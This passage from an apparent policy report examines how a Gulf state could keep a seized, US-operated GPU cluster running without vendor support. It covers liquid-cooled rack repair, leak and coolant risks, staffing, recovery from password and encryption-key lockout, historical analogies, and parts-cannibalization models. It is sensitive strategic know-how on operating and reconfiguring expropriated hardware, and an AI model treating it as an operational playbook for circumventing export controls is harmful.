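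The lasers may be an exception. Converge Digest reports that Broadcom puts them in separate plug-in modules that staff can replace while the switch keeps running. The host state would still need a supply of those modules, and fewer companies make them than make ordinary transceivers. A cluster with plug-in optics would have more failures than one with co-packaged optics, but its staff could fix most of them.

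## Are liquid-cooled rack-scale systems harder to keep alive?

Liquid-cooled rack-scale systems are probably harder to keep running. A host state would find an NVL72 rack harder to repair than nine eight-GPU servers, which hold the same number of GPUs. The standard repair for a dead GPU in the rack is to remove a tray that holds four GPUs, and a coolant leak can shut down a whole row of racks. The trays and the cables between them are a bigger obstacle than the liquid cooling, because they are made only for Nvidia's design. The cooling depends mostly on materials and skills that a country with many air-conditioned buildings already has.

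### Inside the rack

The rack is a tall cabinet with 18 compute trays and nine NVLink switch trays, which slide in and out like drawers. Each compute tray is a complete server with four GPUs, two Nvidia CPUs and its own operating system. Each switch tray has two switch chips that pass data between GPUs. Every GPU has 18 NVLink connections, one to each switch chip (Raffi, Pasquali and colleagues, 2026, *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy*). That makes 1,296 connections in the rack, all running through copper cables at the back.

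The cables come in cartridges that the trays plug into. NVIDIA's *Hardware*, which covers the GB200 version of the rack, describes the cables as passive, so they have no electronics that could burn out or need firmware. Damage would more likely occur when a technician slides in a tray, because its connectors have to meet those on the cartridges exactly. A bent or dirty contact could break one of a GPU's connections.

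Power delivery is one of the sturdier parts of these systems. A GB200 rack has eight power shelves with six power supplies each, and four shelves can carry its full load of about 120 kilowatts. Technicians can swap a power supply while the rack runs. According to Lenovo, a GB300 rack may use 136 kilowatts, so it would need a fifth shelf of the same kind or a slightly lower power limit.

The reference cluster's 444 racks would hold about 8,000 compute trays and 4,000 switch trays.

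### How the heat gets out

On the hottest chips in the rack, cold plates do the work that heatsinks and fans do in an air-cooled server. A cold plate is a metal plate with fins and channels inside, as ASHRAE (2025), the American society of heating and cooling engineers, describes it. Pumps push coolant through the channels, where it absorbs the chip's heat. The rest of the route follows the layout that Berktold, Gullbrand and colleagues, in *Leak Detection and Intervention*, set out for the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares hardware designs:

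1. Warm coolant leaves the tray through a quick disconnect, a fitting that closes itself when a technician pulls the tray out.
2. It enters the manifold, a pipe at the back of the rack that serves all the trays.
3. Pipes carry it to a coolant distribution unit (CDU), which contains a heat exchanger and usually the pumps. One CDU may serve a single rack or a whole row.
4. In the heat exchanger, the heat passes into a separate loop of building water. The two liquids never mix.
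5. The building water carries the heat to chillers, cooling towers or other outdoor equipment, which release it into the air.

The rack also needs cool air for the parts without cold plates. Lenovo says a GB300 rack gives off 118 kilowatts of heat to liquid and 18 kilowatts to air. For all 444 racks, that is 52 megawatts to liquid and 8 megawatts to air, so the host state would have to keep two cooling systems working.

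Several parts of these systems wear out or get used up. The last column of the table is a judgment based on how specialized each part is.

| Part | How it fails | Could the host state get it elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|
| Coolant | Additives run down, dirt and bacteria build up | Yes, if the chemistry matches |
| Filters | Clog | Yes |
| O-rings and other seals | Harden or lose their shape | Yes, in the right material |
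| Quick disconnects | Seals wear with use | Probably |
| Pumps | Motors and bearings wear out | Yes, with some adaptation |
| Cold plates | Channels clog or corrode | Perhaps, from a good workshop |
| Cable cartridges | Contacts bend or get dirty | Probably not |
| Compute and switch trays | Electronics fail | Only as Nvidia equipment |

Lenovo approves three coolants for its GB300 racks: PG25, which is water with 25 percent propylene glycol, and two branded products. Propylene glycol is a bulk chemical, and the cluster would need only small quantities. The additives that prevent corrosion matter more, and the staff would need to know exactly which coolant was in the racks at the cut-off. Many firms, including Chinese ones such as Envicool, make pumps and coolant distribution units.

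### Four GPUs at a time

The table compares the rack with an air-cooled eight-GPU server.

| | Air-cooled eight-GPU server | 72-GPU rack |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest standard replacement for a dead GPU | One GPU module, or the eight-GPU board | A tray with four GPUs |
| What one fault can stop | Usually one server | A tray, a rack or a row of racks |
| Typical cooling fault | A fan fails | A leak, or dirty coolant that slows several racks |
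| What a repair takes | Screwdrivers and some training | Also coolant, pumps, nitrogen and special hoses |

Nvidia lets customers replace very few parts of the GB200 rack. NVIDIA (2025) lists 14 kinds of part that customers can replace in the air-cooled H100 server, including fans, memory and a network card. For the rack, NVIDIA (2025) lists three: power supplies, the modules that manage them and one type of storage drive. GPUs are on neither list, and customers have to contact Nvidia about everything else. A host state would ignore these rules, but it would have fewer published instructions for repairing the rack.

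Lenovo's *Hardware replacement procedures* covers compute trays, switch trays, manifolds and cable cartridges, but only trained technicians are meant to replace them. It has no procedure for replacing a single GPU. A skilled workshop might replace just one of the two main boards in a tray, each of which carries two GPUs and a CPU.

At the middle failure rate of 3 percent a year, about 11 percent of trays, or roughly 920, would have at least one dead GPU after a year. Replacing all of these trays would take about 3,700 GPUs out of service to remove 960 dead ones. It would make more sense to leave most of them running on three GPUs, or to combine working parts from several.

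A dead switch tray affects all 72 GPUs, but in theory only slightly. Each GPU would lose two of its 18 NVLink connections, or 11 percent of its NVLink speed. Whether the rack would keep running without the tray depends on Nvidia's software and firmware, so the staff should test this while they still have spare switch trays.

### Leaks and dirty coolant

Water-based coolant conducts electricity, so a leak can destroy the electronics it touches. NVIDIA handles leaks in the NVL72 at three levels. If a sensor detects liquid inside a compute tray, the tray's controller starts a shutdown timer. If the leak is elsewhere in the rack, the building's control system cuts power to the rack and closes its coolant valves. If the leak is in the pipes that serve a row, the system cuts power to every rack in the row and stops the coolant distribution unit. In a row of eight racks, for example, that would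 stop 576 GPUs until someone found and fixed the leak.

The link between Nvidia's management software and the building's controls requires a Mission Control license. If the license lapsed, the tray controllers and the building's controls could probably still react to leaks that their own sensors detected. A leaking switch tray would be a problem, because Nvidia relies on Base Command Manager to turn the tray off. The host state's programmers could probably write a substitute, since the shutdown command uses Redfish, an open standard.

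Small leaks are more likely than floods, and American national laboratories have dealt with some. Berktold and colleagues describe one system in which a cheap type of O-ring leaked so slowly that the leak sensors never triggered. Staff had to keep topping up the coolant, and they found the cause only after a closer inspection. They moved the sensor cable, put lights under the pipes to make drips visible and switched to O-rings made of another material.

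In a second case, quick disconnects began to leak. Technicians had connected and disconnected them many times during setup, and the weight of the hanging hoses had also pulled the seals out of shape. Better hose supports stopped the leaks without any new parts. A competent local team could have made both repairs. A site that often moves trays around to save parts could develop the same leaks, since every move wears the seals a little more.

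If leak sensors give too many false alarms, tired staff may start to ignore them. Berktold and colleagues suggest alerting an operator when one sensor detects liquid and shutting equipment down automatically only when two do.

Dirty coolant may be a bigger danger than leaks because the same liquid flows through every rack on a loop. Dirt, scale or bacteria can narrow the channels in the cold plates, and GPUs that get too little coolant slow down. If the host state bought a bad batch of coolant or mixed two incompatible products, it could damage hundreds of GPUs at once. The staff could take simple precautions, such as trying any new coolant on one CDU for a few months before using it elsewhere. ASHRAE also recommends laboratory tests after some kinds of filling to check that the blend is uniform, according to StorageReview's *ASHRAE TC 9.9 flags four ways direct-to-chip cooling loops go wrong*.

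Liquid cooling might also make the GPUs last longer, because it keeps their temperature steadier and exposes them to less vibration. *Resiliency considerations with direct liquid cooling* (Davis and Bizo, 2023) describes this benefit as largely unproven. Titan's GPUs did last longer in cooler positions, though they were air-cooled.

### What it takes to swap a tray

Lenovo's *Remove a compute tray* shows what the work involves. The technician turns the tray off, slides it out onto a mechanical lift and caps its connectors, then blows out the coolant with an air compressor for about five minutes. Next, the technician flushes the tray with nitrogen, leaves some inside under pressure and attaches a tag listing the date, pressure and coolant type. Nitrogen is dry, so it helps prevent bacteria from growing in the channels during storage.

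To install a tray, the technician pumps coolant through it until no more bubbles appear, opens and closes a valve several times to release trapped air, and slides the tray into the rack.

Most of the equipment is ordinary. Lenovo suggests a compressor and pump from Milwaukee, a power tool maker, and the pump has a standard garden hose connection. Lenovo supplies the more specialized service kit that connects these tools to the tray, but a machine shop could probably copy it. The host state should make sure the departing technicians leave their kits behind.

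Spare trays also need attention because the nitrogen in them slowly leaks out. Lenovo advises recording the pressure regularly to learn the normal rate of loss. Its *Install a compute tray to the rack* says to replace a tray with a new one if its connectors are damaged or dirty. Without a supplier, inserting a tray carelessly could put four working GPUs out of use until someone managed to repair the damaged connector.

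Air-cooled servers can also be awkward to repair. Nvidia gives technicians 30 seconds to swap a fan module in a running H100 server before its parts risk overheating. To replace the GPU board in one of Dell's eight-GPU servers, technicians must remove the heatsinks in a fixed order and then loosen 16 screws. But they don't have to drain any coolant, and a mistake usually affects only one server.

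### Problems with the first racks

Operators don't seem to have published failure counts for NVL72 racks in service. Most of what outsiders know comes from unnamed sources and concerns the period before or during the first deliveries.

In November 2024 the news site The Information reported that Blackwell GPUs overheated in racks that held 72 of them, and that Nvidia had asked suppliers to change the racks' design several times. Its sources were unnamed Nvidia employees and customers, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Nvidia redesigns 72-GPU AI server racks after Blackwell GPUs overheat*. Some customers considered buying more of the older Hopper chips as a backup, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia reportedly faces thermal challenges with 72-chip Blackwell server racks*. Many outlets repeated the story, but they all relied on The Information's report.

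The Information later reported overheating and faulty connections between chips in the first large shipments. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft had reportedly cut their orders, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA Blackwell AI servers*. In October 2024, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, admitted to a design flaw in Blackwell, but it was in the chip rather than the rack. The Taiwanese news outlet UDN also reported leaks from pipes, quick connectors and hoses made by outside suppliers. According to TweakTown, the leaks were found before mass production, which left time to fix them.

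Suppliers including Foxconn, Dell and Wistron later solved enough of these problems to speed up production, according to a Financial Times report summarized in 3DTested's *Nvidia GB200 production ramps up after suppliers tackle AI server overheating*. The GB300 racks approved for the Gulf are a later version of the same design, so they should include the fixes.

This history is weak evidence about how often the racks fail after years of use, but better evidence about who can fix a design fault. If a type of hose or connector were found to be faulty after the cut-off, the host state could probably replace it in all 444 racks, much as the American laboratory replaced its O-rings. If the fault were in the trays or cable cartridges, only Nvidia and its partners could redesign them.

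### Do modular trays help?

One argument for the rack design is that it is modular. Each tray connects to the coolant manifold as it slides in, and Lenovo advertises that technicians can service trays without draining the coolant. The rack's loop stays full, but a tray must still be emptied before storage. With a filled spare on hand, swapping a tray may be quicker than opening an eight-GPU server and replacing its board. Nvidia also promotes its next racks, with Vera Rubin chips, as faster to assemble and service. This matters in the Gulf because Humain plans to install them.

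Faster service would help a cloud company more than an isolated operator. If the staff replaced all 920 trays that lost a GPU in the first year, they would do two or three swaps a day. If each swap took four hours, which is a guess, the work would take about 3,700 hours, or two people working full-time. Halving the service time would free one of them, but the operator would need just as many replacement trays.

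A simpler design could still prevent some damage by giving technicians fewer chances to bend a contact or leave dirt in a connector. Vera Rubin racks are too new for anyone to have measured this over years of use.

### Thirty seconds without coolant

A liquid-cooled server overheats much sooner than an air-cooled one when its cooling stops. ASHRAE cites tests in which liquid-cooled servers slowed down to protect themselves about 30 seconds after the coolant stopped flowing. Calculations for air-cooled servers give 5 to 10 minutes. The CPUs in the tested servers used far less power than a GB300 tray, and there doesn't seem to be a published figure for the NVL72.

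A rough calculation suggests a similar time. If the rack and its hoses held 50 liters of coolant, which kept circulating but no longer lost heat to the building, a 118-kilowatt load would warm the coolant by about 0.6°C per second, or 20°C in a little over half a minute. If the pumps also stopped, the small amount of liquid inside each cold plate would heat up faster. A larger loop would give more time.

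GPUs slow down and then turn off when they get too hot, so a short cooling failure should interrupt a job rather than destroy a GPU. But ASHRAE has warned that losing cooling can be catastrophic for the most powerful chips, according to Data Center Dynamics' *ASHRAE publishes liquid cooling guidelines as chip power moves into uncharted territory*. Repeated overheating would probably shorten the lives of GPUs that the host state could not replace.

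Most data centers have batteries that run the computers for a few minutes during a power cut, until diesel generators start. With liquid cooling, the coolant pumps need battery power too. In a simulation by the engineering firm Cundall, temperatures passed ASHRAE's limits within seconds when the building had neither backup power for its cooling equipment nor tanks of chilled water. *Why the seconds after failure matter to data centre cooling* (Wild, 2026) reports that the tanks helped most. Cundall sells this kind of analysis, but its model matched a live test to within 0.2°C. Tanks would also suit a host state because they have few parts that can fail.

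The pumps probably shouldn't share batteries with the computers. A pump motor can draw up to 1.5 times its normal current when it starts, which may trip a battery system designed for servers, according to Vertiv's *Why your liquid cooling investment needs dedicated power protection*. Vertiv recommends separate equipment for the pumps, which it also sells. A staff short of batteries might still combine the two systems, but should test the arrangement first.

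Spare CDUs are also worth having. NTT, a Japanese company that runs data centers, installs one more than it needs, according to Data Center Dynamics' *How liquid cooling impacts uptime thinking*. If a site has no spare, the host state could free up a CDU by turning off the racks it cools.

### Summer in the Gulf

Liquid cooling works with fairly warm water, which NVIDIA says reduces or removes the need for chillers in many climates. Gulf summers are probably too hot for this. Outdoor air passes 40°C on most summer days, and a simple radiator can't cool water below the air temperature. Cooling towers can, by evaporating some of the water, but they work poorly in humid coastal air and need a lot of fresh water in a region that gets much of it from desalination. The 8 megawatts of heat that the racks release into the air would need chillers in summer anyway.

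Hot weather also makes recovery harder. According to Wild, chillers in Sydney have had trouble restarting after a failure. The water had become so hot that pressure inside the chillers rose too high, and they shut down again within minutes. A Gulf site could face the same problem after a power cut in August, and staff might have to turn off some racks before the chillers would stay on.

Chinese and Japanese companies make large chillers, and local technicians already maintain thousands of them in the Gulf's towers and shopping malls. Engineers size chillers for the hottest days, so the host state would also have spare cooling capacity for much of the year and could leave major repairs until winter. A site that had lost a third of its chillers might run every rack in January but have to lower the power of its GPUs in July.

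Coordinating the staff may be harder than maintaining the equipment. With air cooling, the building staff deliver cool air to the front of the rack, and the computer staff handle everything behind it. Liquid cooling removes this boundary, and Davis and Bizo found no industry standard for how the two teams should divide the work. At Stargate UAE the two teams would belong to different companies, Khazna and the foreign operator. Before the operator left, the host state would need to find out who had been testing the coolant and where they kept the records.

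## Who would run the cluster after the foreign engineers leave?

The people who look after the building would probably stay, but many of those who look after the computers would leave. The reference cluster might have only 25 to 70 computer staff, and some of them may never have visited the country. How the first weeks went would depend mostly on who had been operating the site. If it was the host state's own company, its staff would already have the passwords. If it was an American cloud company, the host state might have to erase thousands of servers and set them up again before using them.

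### Who works at a large site

Published headcounts for data centers vary widely. A typical one supports fewer than 200 local jobs, according to a US Chamber of Commerce figure in Fortune (2026). Built In's *How to Land a Six-Figure Data Center Job* gives projections of 200 permanent jobs at Google's 500-megawatt campus in Kansas City and about 800 at Microsoft's two new data centers in Wisconsin. Oracle's *AI Data Centers Create Local Jobs* (Pitcock, 2026) claims more than a thousand people per AI site, but Pitcock was writing to persuade the communities around those sites and had a reason to count generously. Classet, which sells recruiting software, gives about 50 permanent jobs for a 250,000-square-foot building, roughly half of them filled by contractors.

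A week has 168 hours, so staffing one post around the clock takes just over four people on 40-hour weeks, or about five allowing for holidays and sick leave. Most high-reliability data centers have at least two to four technicians on site per shift, according to *How to Build a Data Center Workforce for 24/7 Operations* by the recruiter Alpha Apex Group. At five people per post, that means employing 10 to 20 technicians.

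Repairs alone would not need a large team. The reference cluster would need five or six repairs a day in its first year, assuming the middle failure rates for GPUs and other server parts and a multi-plane network. Resets and false alarms would add many more small jobs.

The table gives rough estimates for the reference cluster, not counts from a real site.

| Job | People | Who usually does it, and where |
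|---|---|---|
| Replacing parts in servers and the network | 15–30 | The operator's technicians or contractors, on site |
| Power and cooling | 25–40 | The building's owner or a maintenance contractor, on site |
| Network operations | 5–15 | The operator, often remotely from abroad |
| Cluster software, storage and computer security | 10–25 | The operator, often remotely from abroad |
| Running large training jobs | 10–30 | The customer, usually from abroad |

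Some owners employ the building staff directly and others hire an outside firm, according to the recruiter Blue Signal (2026). The arrangement would make little difference to a host state, which could take over a local maintenance firm's contract and keep the same people.

The jobs in the last three rows are harder to fill. A cloud company uses one central team to run the networks and software of dozens of sites, so a seized site might have no such team. The host state would have to assemble one, and the new team would have extra work, such as testing software from new sources and deciding which broken parts were worth saving. The state would not need the training specialists if it used the cluster only for inference.

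### Locked out on the first day

If the operator's staff leave on the day of the takeover, the servers will still be running, but perhaps nobody left in the building will be able to log in to them. Staff at large operators usually log in through a central service, which may be in another country. The operator would probably cut the site off from this service within hours, because an open connection could expose its other data centers to intruders.

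Nobody seems to have published an account of a GPU cluster changing hands this way, so this section is inferred from how such systems normally work.

| What the host state lacks | What it could do | What it would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Administrator accounts | Reinstall the servers | Settings and records without a copy elsewhere |
| Server-management passwords | Reset them at each machine | Time |
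| Passwords for switches and storage systems | Reset the equipment and configure it again | The old network settings, possibly stored data |
| Disk-encryption keys | Erase the disks and reuse them | Everything on them |
| The cloud company's control software | Install different software | The services that customers used |

The new operators could work faster if they had the server-management passwords. Each server contains a small computer, the baseboard management controller, which can restart the server or reinstall its software over a separate network even when the main operating system has failed. With the passwords, a few people could reinstall the whole cluster from their desks. Otherwise, technicians would have to visit every machine. If each visit took 15 minutes, which is a guess, 4,000 servers would take 1,000 hours, or two and a half weeks for ten people. The version with 72-GPU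 racks has nearly 8,000 compute trays and would take about twice as long. On some models, the technicians might also need the manufacturer's help.

Without the encryption keys, the staff could not recover the data on the servers' disks. Some servers store the key in a chip on the board and unlock their disks whenever they start. Others fetch it from a key server, which may be abroad. A running server has already unlocked its disks, so the staff might not notice a missing key until the next restart. They should therefore restart servers as little as possible until they know where the keys are.

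The GPUs would be unharmed. The host state could erase the disks, install Linux and download openly published models, but it would not recover the operator's own models or training data that existed only on the locked disks. Hospitals, banks and ministries that rented space on the cluster could also lose their records, and the government might care more about those than about any AI model.

Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centers in the UAE and Bahrain in March 2026. Amazon told customers there to move to other regions, according to AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry's vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026), and it moved some computing work abroad itself (Fortune, 2026). In September the company said it could not restart several of the sites, according to Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026). *Iran Drone Strikes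 on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data* (Tangermann, 2026) reported that some customers lost data for good. Amazon was responding to physical damage, but an American operator could also move its customers' work abroad after a seizure, which would leave the host state with the machines but few paying users.

A cloud company's control software consists of hundreds of programs that create virtual machines, check customers' identities and move work away from faulty servers. Amazon, Microsoft and Google each write their own, and parts of it may run in other countries. The host state would do better to replace it with open-source tools than to try to keep it running. Cloud companies also put their own security chips or cards in many servers, and these may block anyone else's software from starting. In the worst case, the host state would have to find other servers for the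 GPU boards.

### Khazna's engineers and Humain's

The UAE has the stronger evidence of local skill, though mostly in running the building. Khazna used to have vendors run its data centers. *Khazna Sets a New Standard for Mission-Critical Data Center Operations* (Mid-East.Info, 2026), a company press release, reports that Khazna's new in-house team grew from 20 people to more than 230 in under a year and took over more than 30 data centers without interrupting service. The team has written over 5,000 operating documents, and only people with the right certificates receive critical work orders. This is encouraging for a host state, but Khazna chose when to make the change and could presumably still call the old vendors.

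The team also looks small, since 230 people across 30 sites is an average of fewer than eight per site, too few to keep two on duty around the clock. Unless neighboring sites share staff, contractors probably still do part of the work. Khazna as a whole had 646 employees in 2025, about 75 percent more than a year earlier. They had been in the job for an average of 1.3 years (Revelio Labs' *How many employees work at Khazna Data Center?*), so few of them can have seen a large cluster age.

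In February 2026 Khazna launched Thuraya, a program that prepares new graduates for engineering and operations jobs at its data centers, according to w.media's *Khazna launches DC skills development graduate program* (2026). Zawya reported that Khazna has also ordered the software that will control its buildings from Presight, another Abu Dhabi company. Khazna's experience with the computers inside is less clear. When Khazna and the American server maker HPE began to offer liquid-cooled hosting in 2024, HPE provided it as a managed service (HPE's *Hewlett Packard Enterprise introduces first managed data center hosting service* (2024)).

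Some people in Abu Dhabi can run a large training job. In 2023 the Technology Innovation Institute, a government research body there, trained the language model Falcon 180B on about 4,000 GPUs, an eighth of the number in the reference cluster. The institute rented the GPUs from Amazon, whose engineers maintained the machines. G42 doesn't seem to publish how many of its employees run GPU clusters.

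Humain has had less time. It was barely six months old in November 2025 (Fortune, 2025), although it inherited people from Aramco Digital, the national oil company's AI unit, and from a state AI company founded in 2021 (Semafor). Its chief executive says it built its own software from scratch (Fierce Network, *Humain plugs in to 'remarkable,' plentiful power for AI advantage*). But the products he described handle tasks such as payroll and procurement, so they are weak evidence that Humain could run thousands of GPUs without help. Humain has also planned a chip design center with Qualcomm that would employ 500 engineers (Tomás, *Humain to launch DCs with US chips in early 2026*). Designing chips is different work from running a cluster, though some of those engineers could help diagnose faults.

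None of these companies seems to publish the nationality of its engineers. About nine in ten UAE residents are foreigners, so many of Khazna's engineers probably are too. Their employer may matter more than their nationality, because an Indian or Egyptian engineer on Khazna's payroll has no head office abroad that could order them home. The US government, however, could forbid its citizens to work on the cluster whoever employed them.

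### Humain's own cluster and an Amazon site

If Washington cut off one of Humain's own clusters, the people already running it could keep doing so, since they would know the passwords and have the network diagrams. They would lose access to the engineers at Nvidia, AMD and Cisco whom they had called about faults they couldn't explain, and this would matter more as the months went by.

An American cloud site would be the opposite case. Amazon plans to invest $5.3 billion in a group of data centers in Saudi Arabia, according to Fierce Network. If the kingdom seized them, it would probably have to reset the equipment, rebuild the network settings, install new software and recruit a team before the GPUs could do any work. Several months seems a reasonable guess for a large site, but a site with locked hardware might take longer or never fully recover.

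Stargate UAE would fall between the two, since a local company knows the building and foreign companies are due to run the computers. G42, which owns the machines, could have asked in its contract for copies of the passwords and keys. Whether it did is not public, and that might be the most useful fact for judging how the cluster would fare.

### The pilots who left the Suez Canal

Egypt lost most of its foreign Suez Canal pilots in a single night in 1956. President Gamal Abdel Nasser had nationalized the Suez Canal Company on July 26. At midnight on September 14, 93 pilots walked out, according to TIME. Egypt had 65 left, but only 33 of them had experience of the canal, so it had lost about three quarters of its experienced pilots. The company had encouraged the pilots to quit, according to EBSCO.

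The first convoy, of 13 ships, left within hours, and a second of 29, the largest in months, arrived on schedule later that day.

| Period | Ships a day |
|---|---|
| Late July to mid-September 1955 | 40 |
| The same weeks of 1956, after nationalization | 42 |
| First week after the walkout | 43 |
| One Sunday in late October 1956 | 36 |

The first two figures come from Egypt's totals of 2,103 and 2,216 ships, given in the UN Security Council's *Letter dated 17 September 1956 from the Representative of Egypt* (1956). Egypt had an obvious interest in reporting a high number, but a week later a TIME correspondent who sailed through the canal reported 301 ships since the walkout, which is consistent with those totals. The State Department's *Report Prepared in the Executive Secretariat of the Department of State* gives the October figure, which came from an American consulate that found no backlog.

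The Suez Canal's pilots had fewer ships to guide than they might have had, because some British and French ships went around Africa instead. Insurers had raised their rates for the canal by 150 percent. The commentary for a British newsreel, archived by Learning on Screen, conceded that Egypt had enough pilots for "the reduced traffic".

Egypt also worked its remaining pilots hard. Only seven of those available, three Egyptians and four Greeks, met the old company's standard for the biggest ships. One of the Egyptians was on his third full trip in five days when TIME's correspondent met him. Egypt planned to use 60 more of its own pilots after a month's training. Another 15 pilots arrived from the Soviet Union and four from Yugoslavia. In *Canal Zone* (1956), British Movietone News showed the first Soviet recruits, filmed within days of the walkout. A German who had worked on the Kiel Canal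 stood on the bridge and took notes.

This first test lasted only about six weeks, because war closed the canal from November 1956 until April 1957. The later record is more convincing. In 1958 the British MP Emrys Hughes recalled the claim that nobody could run the canal without British pilots and asked why more ships were now using it than before. The minister did not dispute the traffic figures (Hansard, 1958).

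The Suez Canal's loss of its foreign pilots is a fair comparison for a cluster that uses standard software. Experienced pilots from other countries learned the local details in weeks, although outsiders had thought the few dozen specialists who left were irreplaceable. Engineers in many countries know Linux, Slurm and InfiniBand, and Chinese companies such as Alibaba have run large GPU clusters for years. Beginners would also do less damage in a data center, because most mistakes there require only a restart, while one bad turn by a pilot could have blocked the canal for days.

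Egypt's task was easier in other ways. The foreign pilots stayed for seven weeks after nationalization, which gave Egypt time to recruit. The canal also had no computer systems for the old company to lock, whereas a cloud company could lock its systems the same day. Egypt didn't depend on the old company for a supply of complex parts either, so its success is evidence about replacing staff, not about keeping GPUs running for years.

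### Russian computing without Western vendors

Russia after its 2022 invasion of Ukraine is a closer technological comparison to the GPU case. Western companies left at different speeds. The American network equipment maker Juniper suspended sales and support, while Nvidia stopped sales, according to a TechTarget list. Oracle suspended all its Russian operations. SAP, a German maker of accounting and supply software for large firms, at first stopped only new sales and kept servicing customers such as the airline Aeroflot, according to the think tank Bruegel.

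By October 2022 SAP had closed its Russian data centers and cloud business, Tech Newsday's *SAP fails to seal Russian exit deal* (2022) reported. But it let maintenance contracts for software on customers' own servers run until the end of 2023, according to Reuters' *SAP plans to discontinue support for Russian & Belarusian customers* (2023). Bruegel had expected the loss of maintenance to hurt Russian companies over the medium term rather than immediately.

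Much of the Western software installed in Russia seems to have kept working. President Putin had ordered a switch away from it by January 1, 2025. A month before the deadline, an infrastructure manager at the Russian company EdgeCenter called it "impossible" to replace Microsoft, Oracle and SAP entirely, Meduza (2024) reported. A manager at another company estimated that about 15 percent of the Western software in Russian industry was hard to replace. If these programs had stopped working in 2022, companies would hardly still have been discussing how to replace them almost three years later. It is harder to tell how much worse they ran without fixes.

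*Russians want to replace SAP with homegrown solutions* (2022) reports that the head of the state telecommunications company Rostelecom believed Russian developers could replace SAP's products with government help. The vendors also never left completely. Microsoft had reportedly offered about a thousand Russian companies a renewal of their licenses by April 2023, and other companies got boxed copies through unofficial imports, according to a Kommersant report summarized by BHRRC. A host state under a strict cut-off couldn't count on such offers.

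The Russian companies had advantages that a host state might not. Their own administrators ran the installed software on company servers, and no foreign operator left with the passwords. Business software also runs on ordinary servers, which many companies make, and a fault rarely stops thousands of machines at once. A better comparison would be the Nvidia supercomputers that the Russian companies Sberbank and Yandex already owned in 2022, but neither company seems to have published repair records for them.

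Thousands of Russia's own IT specialists were also leaving the country by April 2022, even though no vendor had recalled them. Foreign engineers at a Gulf company could leave more easily, since most already have another country to go back to.

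## How long could cannibalization keep the cluster working?

Cannibalization means taking working parts from broken machines to repair others, and it could keep most of the reference cluster running for years. In the high case, where 9 percent of GPUs die each year, about three quarters of the 4,000 eight-GPU servers could still be complete after three years, compared with fewer than one in ten without swapping. At the more likely rate of 3 percent, about nine in ten could be complete with swapping. Nearly all of this gain depends on being able to replace GPUs individually. If the cluster only runs models that are already trained, software that works around dead GPUs can do almost as well for the first few years without any swapping.

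### A simple model

A part that fails at a constant rate of r per year has a chance of exp(−rt) of still working after t years, where exp(x) is e (about 2.718) to the power x. A server needs eight GPUs, each failing at rate g, and one each of several other parts, such as the main board and the power supply, whose failure rates add up to s. The server is incomplete if any part fails, so its total failure rate is 8g + s. Without swapping parts, the share of servers that are complete after t years is exp(−(8g + s)t).

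With perfect swapping, the staff treat all the parts as one pool. If a server has one dead GPU, its seven good ones can replace dead GPUs in seven other servers. The number of complete servers then depends only on the scarcest part. If GPUs fail fastest, the share of servers that are complete is about exp(−gt). The factor of eight drops out because a dead GPU now removes one GPU from the pool instead of disabling a whole server.

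The table uses s = 10 percent.

| GPUs that fail per year | Swapping | Complete after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | None | 71% | 36% | 18% |
| 3% | Perfect | 97% | 91% | 86% |
| 9% | None | 44% | 9% | 2% |
| 9% | Perfect | 91% | 76% | 64% |
| 30% | None | 8% | Under 1% | About 0% |
| 30% | Perfect | 74% | 41% | 22% |

(The 9 percent figures are slightly higher than the GPU survival rates given earlier because those subtracted 9 percent once a year instead of continuously.) No field data support a rate as high as 30 percent. It serves as a stress test, since it is roughly the rate expected if GPUs lasted only about three years. Even at that rate, swapping would keep two fifths of the servers complete after three years.

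The results with swapping assume that no other single part fails faster than the GPUs. If power supplies accounted for the whole 10 percent and the host state couldn't buy any, they would become the scarcest part, and the three-year share for the 3 percent rate would fall from 91 to 74 percent. But power supplies and memory modules are fairly easy to buy, so GPUs and the boards that carry them are more likely to set the limit.

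The work is manageable. At 9 percent, the staff would dismantle about 345 servers in the first year and move about 1,950 GPUs, or five a day, if they started with the servers that had the most dead GPUs. They should test each repaired server before reusing it. The team that trained a language model called Beam runs a test of 2 to 2.5 hours on every repaired server, according to the Reflection Team's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Five such tests a day would take a negligible share of the cluster's time.

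### How many months do spares buy?

If the site has spare GPUs equal to a fraction f of its installed GPUs, the cluster stays at full size for f/g years and then declines along the same curve.

| Spare GPUs on site | 3% fail per year | 9% fail per year | 30% fail per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 640 (2%) | 8 months | 3 months | Under 1 month |
| 1,600 (5%) | 20 months | 7 months | 2 months |
| 3,200 (10%) | 40 months | 13 months | 4 months |

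At 9 percent, a stock of 1,600 spares would raise the share of complete servers after three years from 76 to 80 percent. This gain is useful but much smaller than the gain from swapping itself.

Some of these spares may already be installed. A reserve like IBM's, which is 10 percent of the servers, could last about 40 months at the 3 percent rate if the staff used it for parts, compared with five months if every crashed server stayed out of use. But the host state couldn't use all of it for parts, because the reserve also covers servers that are down for a few hours. Companies that run models for customers also routinely keep spare GPUs to cover the minutes it takes to restart a failed copy of a model, according to *Fast Recovery for LLM Serving via Decoupled Device Memory Lifetime in Dynamo* (2026).

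Particle accelerators have a similar problem because many of their parts take a long time to replace. *Reliability Considerations for the Operation of Large Accelerator User Facilities* (2016) recommends buying at least one spare for everything that can break while the facility is under construction. A site needs more than one if a new part takes about as long to arrive as the system usually runs between failures, and for a seized cluster that had been cut off, some parts would never arrive.

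Cannibalization helps little with equipment that exists in only one or two copies. The cluster has 4,000 copies of every server part, so dead servers can supply replacements. But the cluster may have only a few storage controllers or management servers, and nothing to take parts from when one fails. A host state with a limited budget should probably buy spares for these first.

### The smallest part that staff can replace

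The model assumes that technicians can remove one GPU and install another. If they have to discard a whole unit of n GPUs whenever one of them dies, the share that survives is exp(−ngt).

| Smallest unit that staff can swap | 3% a year, after 3 years | 3%, after 5 years | 9% a year, after 3 years | 9%, after 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One GPU | 91% | 86% | 76% | 64% |
| Half of a rack tray (two GPUs) | 84% | 74% | 58% | 41% |
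| Rack tray (four GPUs) | 70% | 55% | 34% | 17% |
| Eight-GPU board | 49% | 30% | 12% | 3% |

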